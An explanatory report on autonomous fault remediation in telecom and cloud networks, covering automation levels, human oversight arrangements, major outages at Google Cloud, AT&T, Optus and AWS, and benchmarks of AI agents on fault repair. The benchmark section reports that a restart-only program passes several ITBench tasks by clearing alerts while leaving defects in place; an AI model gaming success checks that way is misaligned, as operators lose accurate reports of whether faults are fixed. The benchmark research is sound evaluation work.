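# Autonomous remediation in telecom and financial networks: when software may act without human approval, and how to audit it

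## What is autonomous remediation, and where does the human stand?

Autonomous remediation means that software finds and corrects a fault in a network or computer system without a person approving the correction at the time. The action may be small, such as restarting a crashed process, or large, such as moving a whole service from a failed site to a standby (a failover) or halting trading on a stock exchange. Telecom operators, cloud providers, exchanges and payment systems all run such software, and much of it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some newer systems use AI agents, which are built on language models and use tools to carry out steps they plan themselves.

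Operators want autonomous remediation because their networks have grown too large for their staff to manage by hand. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes companies that manage several vendors' equipment across millions of cells and service settings, with more alarms each day than a control room could reasonably read. Software can also correct some faults in seconds, while an on-call engineer has to wake up, log in and diagnose the problem.

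A mobile network has three main parts, called domains. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. The transport network carries traffic between those sites and the operator's data centres over optical fibre, microwave links and routers. The core network, which runs in those data centres, checks who each subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic to the internet and other operators. A failed base station may cut off service in a few streets, whereas a fault in the core can cut off subscribers across a whole country.

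In financial infrastructure, an exchange collects orders to buy and sell and matches them. A payment system carries instructions to move money between accounts at different banks. A settlement system makes the final transfer of the security to the buyer and the cash to the seller, after which neither owes the other anything. All three run on servers and networks that break in familiar ways, but a corrective action here can also disturb the record of who owns what.

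### A line card that drops packets

Engineers describe the software's work as a closed loop, in which it repeatedly observes the network, analyses what it finds, decides, acts and checks the result. It might, for example, encounter a faulty line card, a replaceable board that holds ports on a router in the transport network. If the card carries 40 gigabits of traffic a second and a memory fault begins to destroy two packets in every hundred, video calls will stutter across a town.

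In the observation step, the monitoring software reads the router's counters every few seconds and finds that more packets enter the card than leave it. Analysis means ruling out other explanations. The optical signal arrives at normal strength, so the fibre is probably sound. The queues are short, so congestion is not the cause. The neighbouring cards lose no packets. The likely cause is therefore the card itself.

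The software looks for another route for the traffic. A second route can carry 100 gigabits a second and currently carries 45, and the operator lets its routes fill to 90. Moving the 40 from the faulty link would bring the second route to 85, so the traffic fits. The software then raises the metric that the routing protocol assigns to the faulty link, and the routers around it switch to the second route. A minute later, the software reads the counters again. If the loss has stopped and the second route isn't dropping packets, the change stays. If the second route has started to drop packets too, the software restores the old metric, which is called a rollback. Finally, it opens a repair ticket that names the card and includes the evidence.

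*Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), a report sponsored by the equipment makers Nokia and ZTE, defines closing the loop as collecting and analysing data to find an improvement and then making the change automatically. It also describes a continuous process of monitoring and adjusting. The continuity matters because a script that shifts traffic without checking the result cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that has spread the congestion to a healthy route.

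Moving the traffic stopped the fault from affecting customers, but the card will stay broken until a technician replaces it. Until then, the second route carries 85 gigabits a second with no backup if it fails. Customers can't tell that the backup is gone, and an operator that closes the incident once the packet loss stops loses track of it too, which is why the ticket is part of the loop.

Some repairs need no physical work. If a bad configuration caused the fault, restoring the previous one may fix it. A restart is harder to classify because it may get a process that has run out of memory working again without removing the bug that used up the memory, so the fault comes back a week later.

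TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a plan from an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, draws the same boundary between remote and physical work. Its target for highly automated fault management is for software to fix whatever it can reach remotely, with manual review for certain faults. When a fault needs someone on site, for example to replace a board, the software should provide an accurate diagnosis and recommend a fix. TM Forum envisions robots making such visits only at the highest level of its scale. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance of mobile operators, describes a fault workflow that can also end with field engineers on site, helped by AI assistants.

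### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before it runs. A human on the loop watches while actions run without approval, and can stop or reverse them. NGMN uses the terms similarly, with engineers in the loop approving decisions that agents propose and engineers on the loop intervening in exceptional circumstances. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the action or watches closely enough to stop it, and they learn of it afterwards from a log, a ticket or a customer.

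By these definitions, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop actions are both autonomous remediation, but an action that waits for approval is not, however sophisticated the software that proposed it. The difference between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop can be small in practice. If the traffic shift takes two seconds, an engineer at a dashboard has no real chance of stopping it, so being "on the loop" only means being able to undo it.

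The question of whether a system has a human in the loop rarely has a yes-or-no answer, because the human's role can change from step to step. The line card fault involves every arrangement. People are out of the loop for observation and analysis, since nobody reviews each counter reading. For the traffic shift, an engineer in the network operations centre may be on the loop, seeing the change appear on a screen with a button to reverse it. If the software also proposes restarting the card to try to clear the memory fault, the operator may well want a person in the loop, because a restart would cut off customers on the card's other ports for some minutes. The software then opens the ticket without anyone's permission, and a technician replaces the card by hand.

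NGMN's fault-management scenario allows the same mixture, with agents making some repairs automatically and a person in or on the loop for high-risk steps.

People also make decisions before the loop starts. Someone at the operator chose the 90-gigabit ceiling and decided that a traffic shift below it needs no approval. When the software moves the traffic at three in the morning, it applies a judgement an engineer made months earlier, perhaps when the network was different.

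### TM Forum's levels

The telecom industry mostly measures automation on a scale from 0 to 5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. TM Forum divides the work into five activities and asks who is responsible for each. Intent is setting a goal, such as keeping packet loss below a given figure. Awareness is knowing what is happening, analysis is working out why, decision is choosing what to do, and execution is doing it. The table follows TM Forum's scheme.

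| Level | Intent | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | People | Shared | People | People | Shared |
| 2, partial | People | Shared | Shared | People | System |
| 3, conditional | People | System | Shared | Shared | System |
| 4, high | Shared | System | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

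Software takes over execution early and intent, the setting of objectives, last. The industry focuses mostly on the step from Level 3 to Level 4, where the system takes over all analysis and decisions. According to Webb and Bushaus, machines at Level 3 help people decide but still depend on their oversight. At Level 4, a person still helps set the objective, and the system works out how to meet it.

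A system's level on the scale does not determine whether a given action needs human approval, so that has to be checked for each action. TM Forum describes Level 2 as closed-loop operation of specific equipment under fixed rules, but also says that people make the decisions. These descriptions are consistent only if the human decision is writing the rules. A line-card script with fixed thresholds might therefore rate no higher than Level 2, even though it moves live traffic without human approval. Level 4 still allows for human approval, since its target for fault management includes manual review of certain faults and TM Forum asks for automatic processing of at least 90% of the sub-scenarios.

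TM Forum awards a level to a scenario, not to a whole company. A scenario is one operation flow in one network domain, such as fault management in the radio access network. TM Forum lists eleven flows, from network planning and deployment through fault management to complaint handling and energy saving. An assessor picks a flow and a domain, then works through a questionnaire on the five activities. An operator can therefore be at Level 4 for fault management in its radio network but at Level 2 in its transport network. Only Level 5 applies to all scenarios at once, and nobody can hold it yet because, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026), no established standard for assessing it exists.

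An award can be narrower still. Digital Nasional Berhad, which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, obtained a partial Level 4 validation for radio fault management that covers three of the assessment's five fault categories (equipment, communications and environmental). Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) gives the company's own estimate that these make up 98% of its day-to-day incidents. This is a share of incidents, so the remaining 2% could still include the most damaging ones.

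### How far the industry had got by late 2026

TM Forum opened its validation service in June 2025. Operators submit their own evaluation data, and TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes the result as an independently audited benchmark, but that description does not establish how much the audit proves. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports figures that TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, announced in Bangkok. By November 2026 the association had issued 53 Level 4 certifications to 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators a year earlier, and 87% of the certifications came from Asia. Telecoms Tech News reported 40 certifications at 17 operators in June 2026. Another figure, 48 certifications in November 2025, is not comparable because TM Forum (2025) included Levels 2 and 3 in that total.

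The total grew quickly, from 15 to 53 in a year, but operators that hold any scenarios still average fewer than three each. By comparison, TM Forum has identified 20 high-value scenarios for 2025 to 2027 alone.

Autonomy is advancing much more slowly across operators' businesses as a whole. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% the year before. With 125 respondents, two percentage points is two or three people, so the rise may not be real. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), which reports the survey, also reports TM Forum's admission that its evaluation tool is too subjective and high-level.

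Other estimates disagree about where most operators stand. NGMN places them at Level 2 or 3. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network puts 79% at Level 0 or 1, with only 22% expecting to reach Level 4 by 2030. TM Forum reports that 81% are aiming for Level 4 or above by then. Some of the gap between the last two figures exists because operators can aim for a level they don't expect to reach. But Accenture's 79% contradicts NGMN's estimate unless the studies sampled different companies or graded them differently. The certification count is more reliable than these rough operator-wide shares because it counts something definite.

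In June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, won a Level 4 validation for service assurance with a system from Ericsson (2026). The validation covers a single service in the fixed wireless domain, which delivers broadband by radio to 800,000 homes and businesses. The system responds to atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals so that they interfere with service and slow it down. An AI agent turns the service objective into tasks, and the system predicts the degradation, isolates its cause, and chooses and carries out a countermeasure, with automatic rollback available. The assessment gave all eight capability areas the highest option, for a score of 4.0. No operator can prevent ducting, so the countermeasures only limit its effect, like the traffic shift away from the line card.

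Ericsson says all of this happens "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". Later in the same announcement, it drops the qualifier and says "no human intervention required". The qualifier matters because it implies there is another flow for events that don't fit the standard one. Ericsson gives no figure for how often NBN Co uses that other flow, and doesn't say what the staff do when it does. Telecoms Tech News advises asking about both for any Level 4 claim, as well as who is on the roster at the time. The same article cites research by TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

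## What has conventional automation achieved, and how has it caused outages?

Facebook, now Meta, has let software repair its data centre networks without human approval for years. In *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018) examined thousands of network incidents at the company between 2011 and 2018, and counted what its automated repair software did during April 2018. Most of the researchers had ties to Facebook, so this is an operator's account of its own system.

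In these data centres, a rack switch connects each rack of servers to the network. Fabric switches link the rack switches to one another, and core devices link one data centre to the next. A central program monitors the equipment for problems, such as a missed heartbeat (the regular signal that shows a device is running) or a setting that doesn't match the rest of the network. It then tries a repair, such as restarting a port, restarting the whole device, or wiping the device's storage and restoring it. If the repair fails, the program opens a ticket for a technician.

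| Device | Share of faults the software fixed | Average wait before the repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switch | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Core device | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Facebook's repair program fixed faults in seconds, but most repairs waited in a queue for a day or more because engineers gave rack and fabric switches a low priority. For those switches, the program mainly saved labour. It saved time on core devices, which went to the front of the queue because they connect whole data centres. But it also failed most often on core devices, because many ran vendors' own software, which didn't work with the program. People still had to handle a quarter of core-device faults.

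The word "fixed" also somewhat overstates what the software did. Half of the repairs turned an unresponsive port off and on again. Another 32.4% restarted a service that had failed to back up a configuration file, which is useful, but the failure may never have affected a user. In a further 8.5%, the software found a broken fan or an unresponsive device, gathered the details and passed the job to a technician. Meza and colleagues list these handovers among the repairs. If the success rates also include them, the share of faults that the software corrected by itself is closer to 90% than to 99.7%.

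Automated repair probably did reduce outages. Facebook's older networks, which used switches from outside vendors, had 2.8 times as many incidents as its newer ones with automated repair. Meza and colleagues credit the repair software and automatic failover, but the newer networks also had simpler switches and a different layout, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Maintenance also changed during the study. Before 2014, technicians often repaired devices that were still carrying traffic. The later practice of moving traffic away first meant that a botched repair did less harm.

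The remaining incidents came from faults that the software had neither detected nor fixed. Routine maintenance caused 17% of them, hardware failures 13%, misconfiguration 13%, and accidents, such as disconnecting the wrong device, 11%. Engineers never found the cause of 29%. People working on the network therefore caused many of these incidents, so a fair assessment of automation has to compare it with human operators.

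However, a success rate counts every fault equally, and a single bad action can do more harm than thousands of port restarts do good. The four outages below were severe enough that the operators or public authorities published detailed accounts. These accounts show how automation fails but not how often, because operators don't publish such reports when nothing goes wrong. In all four outages, the software followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, and the mistakes were ordinary, such as a wrong label or a check made too early.

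### Google Cloud: maintenance at one site stops controllers at several

Google's data centres run cluster management software, which assigns programs to machines. When a building's power supply needs work, for example, the software clears the affected machines. It moves each program elsewhere or stops it until the work is over, depending on the program's label.

Some of those programs form the network control plane, which works out routes for traffic. Google ran several copies of it at each site, under separate clusters, so that losing one would do no harm. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage of 2 June 2019 to two wrong settings and a bug. One setting made the automation stop the control plane during maintenance, and the other made its clusters eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. Either setting was normally harmless, but the bug allowed the maintenance software to stop several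 independent clusters at once, even in different places.

At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, a maintenance event of that rare type began at one site. The automation listed the clusters to stop there and stopped them all, including some that also ran control programs for other sites.

As a second safeguard, Google designs its network equipment to "fail static", which means that it keeps following its last instructions if the control plane disappears. That worked for a few minutes. Then the routes between some sites dropped out, and the remaining links filled up. Four cloud regions, two in the United States and one each in Canada and Brazil, were unreachable for much of the outage. In one American region, 96.2% of requests to Google's storage service failed.

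Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to use the same congested network. Some travelled to secure facilities that Google keeps for catastrophic failures. They found the cause and halted the maintenance software at 1:01 p.m. By then the stopped control planes had lost their configuration data, and engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. Full service returned at 4:10 p.m., 4 hours and 25 minutes after the start. In three regions, the control software for private network connections had also entered a fail-safe state meant to block incorrect changes, and engineers had to release it separately.

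This failure came from an action applied more widely than anyone intended. Google's spare copies protected it against the breakdown of any one copy, but not against an instruction that every copy would carry out.

This software was performing maintenance, which isn't strictly remediation. But it could shut down running programs without approval, and a remediation system needs the same power to restart or isolate equipment. Google Cloud kept the maintenance software switched off until it had safeguards against shutting down programs in several locations at once. It also committed to making the cluster software reject such requests from any source, so that safety would no longer depend on the maintenance software being free of bugs.

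### AT&T: protect mode disconnects every phone

During AT&T Mobility's outage of 22 February 2024, an automatic action affected the entire country while apparently working as designed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, describes the events in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). At 2:42 a.m. Central time, during a routine maintenance window, an employee added a wrongly configured piece of equipment to the live network to expand its capacity. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review such changes, but no one had reviewed this one, and nothing in the system blocked it.

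The next equipment along the path lacked controls against this kind of error and passed the bad traffic further into the network. AT&T had configured the network to enter "protect mode" in response to such a threat, which cuts connections to keep a fault from spreading. At 2:45 a.m., protect mode separated the systems that process voice calls and 5G data from the towers and switches, and every device on the network lost its connection.

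The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 911 emergency calls failed. Phones could still reach 911 if they latched on to another company's tower, but not if they latched on to one of AT&T's.

AT&T removed the faulty equipment in a little under two hours. But when protect mode lifted, all the disconnected phones tried to register with the network at once and overloaded the registration systems. Engineers spent the morning rebooting systems and closing off access to the congested ones. They gave priority to FirstNet, the service for police, fire and ambulance crews, whose infrastructure was back by 5:00 a.m. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some calls kept failing into the afternoon.

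It is hard to say whether protect mode was a mistake, because the FCC gives no estimate of the damage the error would have done if it had spread. A shorter outage with corrupted core systems might have been worse. The FCC did find that proper controls on the neighbouring equipment would have prevented the outage, and that AT&T had set up protect mode without preparing for the rush of registrations that follows it. Operators that build a mechanism to disconnect all their customers also need a way to reconnect them.

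Within 48 hours, AT&T had scanned its network for other equipment that lacked the same controls and had added them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't begin until someone confirms that the peer review has happened. The FCC mentions other improvements to resilience but no specific remedy for the registration surge. In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC judged that established best practices would probably have prevented or limited the outage. All the practices it listed had existed for almost a decade or longer.

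### Optus: 90 routers apply the same limit

A single network-wide response disconnected AT&T's customers. Optus, an Australian operator, had lost its network three months earlier through about 90 separate responses by individual routers, each reasonable for the router involved.

Routers tell one another which internet addresses they can reach, and each router can store only a limited number of these entries. To prevent overload, a router disconnects when the number of entries passes a safety limit.

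On 8 November 2023, Singtel, the Singaporean company that owns Optus, upgraded software on the international exchange that supplied some of Optus's routing information. While the usual link was out of use, the information arrived through another router with a different configuration. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the number of addresses spreading through the network rose sharply and exceeded the preset limit on one router after another. At 4:05 a.m. the routers disconnected themselves from the core, and Optus lost its mobile, internet and fixed-line services nationwide.

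The companies described the cause differently. Optus first pointed to the upgrade, and Singtel replied that the upgrade wasn't the root cause. Optus then told senators that the upgrade was the trigger and the configuration of its own routers was the root cause. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured. Optus described the limits as Cisco's default settings in its submission, quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then Optus's chief executive, told the Senate committee that the company had relied on "a failsafe on those Cisco routers that our team was not aware of".

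By the chief executive's account, Optus's team didn't know this limit existed, whereas someone at the operator in the line card example had chosen the 90-gigabit ceiling. The Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* records that none of Optus's reviews had identified the danger of all 90 routers shutting down together, and that the company had no plan for an outage on that scale.

If one router had disconnected, others could have carried its traffic. Redundancy works when faults are independent, but the Optus routers all received the same flood and applied the same rule. A sensible local rule that depends on spare capacity for its safety can remove all of that capacity if many devices follow it at once.

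Facebook's services went down on 4 October 2021. According to the company, a maintenance command disconnected the backbone between its data centres. Its domain name servers, which browsers and apps use to find Facebook, followed a rule to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. When one server is isolated, that rule sends users to a healthy one. With the backbone down, every name server lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook even though the name servers were still running.

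*Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) describes a local check used in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An automatic system may disable a faulty link only if the switch at its end keeps enough working links to the rest of the network. This stops the software from cutting off that switch, but it doesn't by itself detect whether similar actions elsewhere are using up the same spare capacity further along the route.

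The Optus outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses. Trains in Melbourne stopped for an hour because drivers couldn't talk to their control centre. Optus didn't begin a hard reboot of the network until 10:30 a.m., more than six hours after the failure, and staff had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 locations by hand. Most customers had service again by 2:00 p.m., and Optus declared the outage over at 4:00 p.m.

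Calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed because parts of Optus's 3G network didn't shut down automatically. When a base station loses its connection to the core, it should stop transmitting, or "wilt", so that phones search for another operator's network and can make emergency calls there. Optus's 4G and 5G stations wilted, but parts of its 3G network kept transmitting even though they couldn't carry calls. Some phones detected those signals and never looked for another network. Optus first reported that 229 emergency calls had failed. More than two months later, it raised the figure to at least 2,697.

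A government-commissioned review reached this explanation partly from information from Optus, and its expert advice supported it. The Australian Government calls the failure to wilt the principal cause of the emergency call problems and reports Optus's assurance that the fault is fixed. Optus also changed the configuration of its gateway routers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Emergency calls on the Optus network failed again in September 2025. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) reports that about 75% of Triple Zero calls from the affected areas failed over almost 14 hours.

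### AWS: an old plan overwrites a new one

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage in October 2025 that started with a decision based on out-of-date information. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numeric addresses of servers that can handle the request.

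Those addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity or machines fail, so software keeps the list up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components of this software. A Planner checks which machines are healthy and regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the plans. AWS uses three so that the work can continue if one breaks.

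An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through DynamoDB's DNS names one at a time. It usually finishes quickly, and the check remains valid throughout.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran into unusual delays. Suppose it was applying plan 100. While it retried its updates, the Planner kept writing plans, and another Enactor applied plan 120 everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region and overwrote plan 120 with plan 100, because it was relying on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now many plans out of date.

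Meanwhile, the fast Enactor had started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. Plan 100 was old enough to qualify, so the clean-up deleted it even though it was now in force. (The plan numbers are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS.) The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not repair DNS as it normally would.

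Programs began failing to connect at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes later and manually restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw and add protection against incorrect plans.

Each step in this sequence was reasonable given the information it used. Any closed loop with a delay between its check and its action risks acting on stale information. The line card software would run the same risk if another program filled the second route with traffic in the seconds between the capacity calculation and the switch. Repeating the check immediately before the change would shorten the delay. Software that runs in several copies has to perform the check and the change as one indivisible step to eliminate the delay completely.

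### AWS: one correction sets off the next

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but the outage lasted until the afternoon. Automatic corrections triggered by the after-effects of the first fault caused some of the later damage.

While DynamoDB was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers couldn't complete its regular checks on them. Its leases on the servers, short-term records that it is managing them, began to expire, and a server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, which added to the load. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began selectively restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were restored.

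New virtual machines could start again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The health-checking software for the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across machines, then put new machines into service before their settings had arrived. It removed the machines when their checks failed and put them back when the next checks succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-checking system, which delayed more checks and triggered failovers that took whole groups of machines out of service, many of them healthy. Applications lost connections when the remaining machines couldn't carry the load.

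AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failovers, which had been making the outage worse, and the healthy machines returned to service. AWS left the failovers off until 2:09 p.m.

Other automated corrections also caused problems that morning. Amazon Redshift, a service for analysing large data sets, replaces a machine when its security credentials expire without renewal. The outage had caused many credentials to expire, so the software began replacing machines when AWS could barely start new ones. The stalled replacements left some customers' databases unable to answer queries, the last of them until the early hours of 21 October. Replacing a machine is a sound response to an isolated fault, but here it took databases out of use because the whole region was short of replacements.

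Facebook had seen a much smaller version of this mechanism in 2013. Meza and colleagues describe a faulty hardware module that interrupted traffic for five minutes. The traffic shifted quickly to other network devices, and the sudden load exhausted the processors of web and cache servers, which failed 2.4% of requests.

AWS's report gives no total for the customers affected. The outage reached well beyond Amazon's own services, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it disabled the messaging app Signal for hours. Afterwards, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also planned to slow incoming work when the queue for network settings grows too long. Both changes limit the harm even when the software misdiagnoses a fault.

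### Why reversing the cause didn't end the outage

In three of the four cases, most of the outage came after engineers had stopped or reversed the original error. The times below are measured from the start of each outage and come from the official accounts.

| Outage | People acted on the cause | Service returned to normal | What took up the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2019 | 1 h 16 min (halted the maintenance software) | 4 h 25 min | Rebuilding lost configuration data |
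| Optus, 2023 | 6 h 25 min (began the reboot) | About 12 h | Restarting devices and restoring sites |
| AT&T, 2024 | Just under 2 h (removed the equipment) | At least 12 h | Phones registering all at once |
| AWS, 2025 | 2 h 37 min (restored DNS) | About 14 h 30 min | Expired leases, backlogs and failovers |

In the line card example, a rollback is nearly enough, because the neighbouring routers return to the old route as soon as they receive the old metric. AT&T's rollback removed the faulty equipment but couldn't restore the registrations of 125 million devices. AWS's engineers restored the DNS addresses, but the leases that had already expired stayed expired. Larger actions have more of these side effects outside the system that took them, so being able to roll them back is a poorer guide to how long customers will be without service.

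Two of the companies included improvements to recovery in their fixes. Google Cloud decided to have each control plane store a copy of its configuration, which it expected to cut recovery time by a factor of about ten. AWS began building tests that put its lease-recovery process under heavy load, because the process had worked in normal operation but collapsed the first time a whole region needed it.

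## Can AI agents be relied on to diagnose and correct faults?

The software in those outages followed rules, and a rule covers only the faults that its author anticipated. The line card software checks for a few known causes of packet loss. If packets disappear because last night's update to a neighbouring router mishandles one type of traffic, none of the rules fits, and the software either does nothing or moves traffic away from a healthy card. An AI agent could search the router's logs, find the update in the change records, check the manufacturer's list of known bugs and propose going back to the old version.

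Language models suit this work because much of what an engineer needs to know is written in ordinary prose, which conventional scripts can make little use of. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, gives manuals, work orders and shift handover notes as examples.

An operator that uses a language model instead of a simple script gives up some predictability. A simple script makes the same choice whenever it receives the same readings, so an engineer can test it in advance. A language model usually chooses each word of its output partly at random, so the same alarm may lead to a traffic shift one day and a restart the next, and one successful test doesn't guarantee that the next run will go the same way. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) considers this randomness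 incompatible with safety-critical work unless other software constrains it. The paper's remedies include fixed formats for the model's output, agreement between several independent runs on critical decisions, and conventional checks on every plan before it runs.

Predictable software can still be unsafe. Optus's routers caused a national outage by doing exactly what their configuration required. But engineers could have discovered that behaviour beforehand by filling a test router's address table, and they could have relied on the other routers to behave the same way.

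### What Deutsche Telekom's agents do

Since November 2025, Deutsche Telekom has used an AI agent called the RAN Guardian, which it built with Google's Gemini models, to prepare its German mobile radio network for crowds. The company describes three steps, each with its own agent. The first agent searches public directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. The second works out whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, watches them during the event and recommends changes. The third carries out the changes by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records what it did. Deutsche Telekom's *AI Agents*, an article from before the launch, adds that the system can switch off some frequency bands in quiet periods.

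All the performance figures come from the company. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the RAN Guardian started more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it identified about 130 events and parades and checked the 611 mobile sites that served them. Five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them. Geelen also reports that the time to manage a major event fell from hours to around a minute. At the launch, the company reported a smaller improvement, from roughly an hour to a few minutes.

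These figures show that the agent acts without approval, but not how often it acts correctly. To show that, the company would have to publish how many of the 100 actions improved service, how many it reversed, and how similar sites performed without the agent. The Carnival figures also cover only five adjusted sites, which is very few for judging reliability.

The task is also easier than most fault repair. A Christmas market has a known place and date, the likely problem is congestion, and the remedy is a change to radio settings. A bad adjustment might slow phones around the market. Event traffic is therefore a sensible place to start, but the agent's record there is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar router fault.

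Deutsche Telekom's next system, MINDR, has a much wider scope and is meant to follow a service across the radio, transport and core networks, find the cause of a problem and support the repair. Geelen's announcement, published before a trade show in March 2026, described MINDR as tested, with the first production releases planned for later that year. The company's factsheet, *MINDR* (Deutsche Telekom, 2026), lists agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate", a phrase that doesn't specify which actions need approval. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company will keep human approval for critical changes. Neither the announcement nor the factsheet defines a critical change. The definition matters more for MINDR than for the RAN Guardian because a mistake in the core can affect the whole country.

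### Tests with known faults

Researchers can measure reliability more directly by breaking a test system themselves, because they then know what the fault is. Most of their benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use web applications on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they crash. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands, and has to work out what is wrong.

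Three early benchmarks became models for later ones. AIOpsLab has 48 tasks that cover detecting, diagnosing and correcting faults. ITBench has 42 scenarios for the same kind of work, and others on security and cost. OpenRCA has 335 tasks that test only diagnosis. It uses recorded data, so the agent can't run new checks to test a theory.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares how these benchmarks check whether a repair has worked. AIOpsLab requires every service to be up afterwards, and ITBench requires the alert to clear. A system can pass either test while still broken. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that only keeps restarting things could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

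SREGym, which Clark and colleagues released in May 2026, tests agents on 90 faults in live test systems. It checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The agent must also submit a diagnosis, which another language model grades using a nine-question checklist. The grader's verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every fault. The table shows the results for runs without distracting events.

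| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful correction | Both | Both, on new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents, while Stratus is a specialist agent that can undo a failed repair and try again. On the 34 faults from AIOpsLab and ITBench, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 83.3%. Those older tasks are now fairly easy for a good agent.

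The main argument for using agents is that they can deal with faults nobody planned for. The last column is relevant to this because it covers 13 problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks and several faults at once. Success fell steeply for every agent. Chance probably affects these figures a good deal, since each agent had only 39 runs and Claude Code's result rose to 48.7% when the researchers added distractions. Even so, no agent succeeded in half of its runs.

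A success rate of 28% could still be useful, but only if the failed attempts do no damage. Rule-based software with no matching rule would correct none of these faults, and an engineer could take over the faults the agent failed to fix.

### Finding the cause

Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to pursue the first plausible problem they found. When the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting, every agent's diagnosis score fell. Some agents saw evidence of the real fault but discarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

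In one problem, the researchers made disk reads fail intermittently. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run. Other problems involved overload that continues after its trigger has gone, as happened with AWS's lease renewals in October 2025. Agents usually found the application setting that contributed to the overload, but none identified both causes that together kept it going.

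The most informative test for telecom networks is *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from a team of mostly Huawei researchers. They took real maintenance cases and recorded the output that routers and other devices from several manufacturers gave for each command. The agent issues commands and receives the recorded output. In 126 of the tasks, it has to name the faulty device, the faulty part of it (such as an interface or a route) and the cause, and the answer counts only if all of these are correct.

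| Who diagnosed the faults | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.6% |
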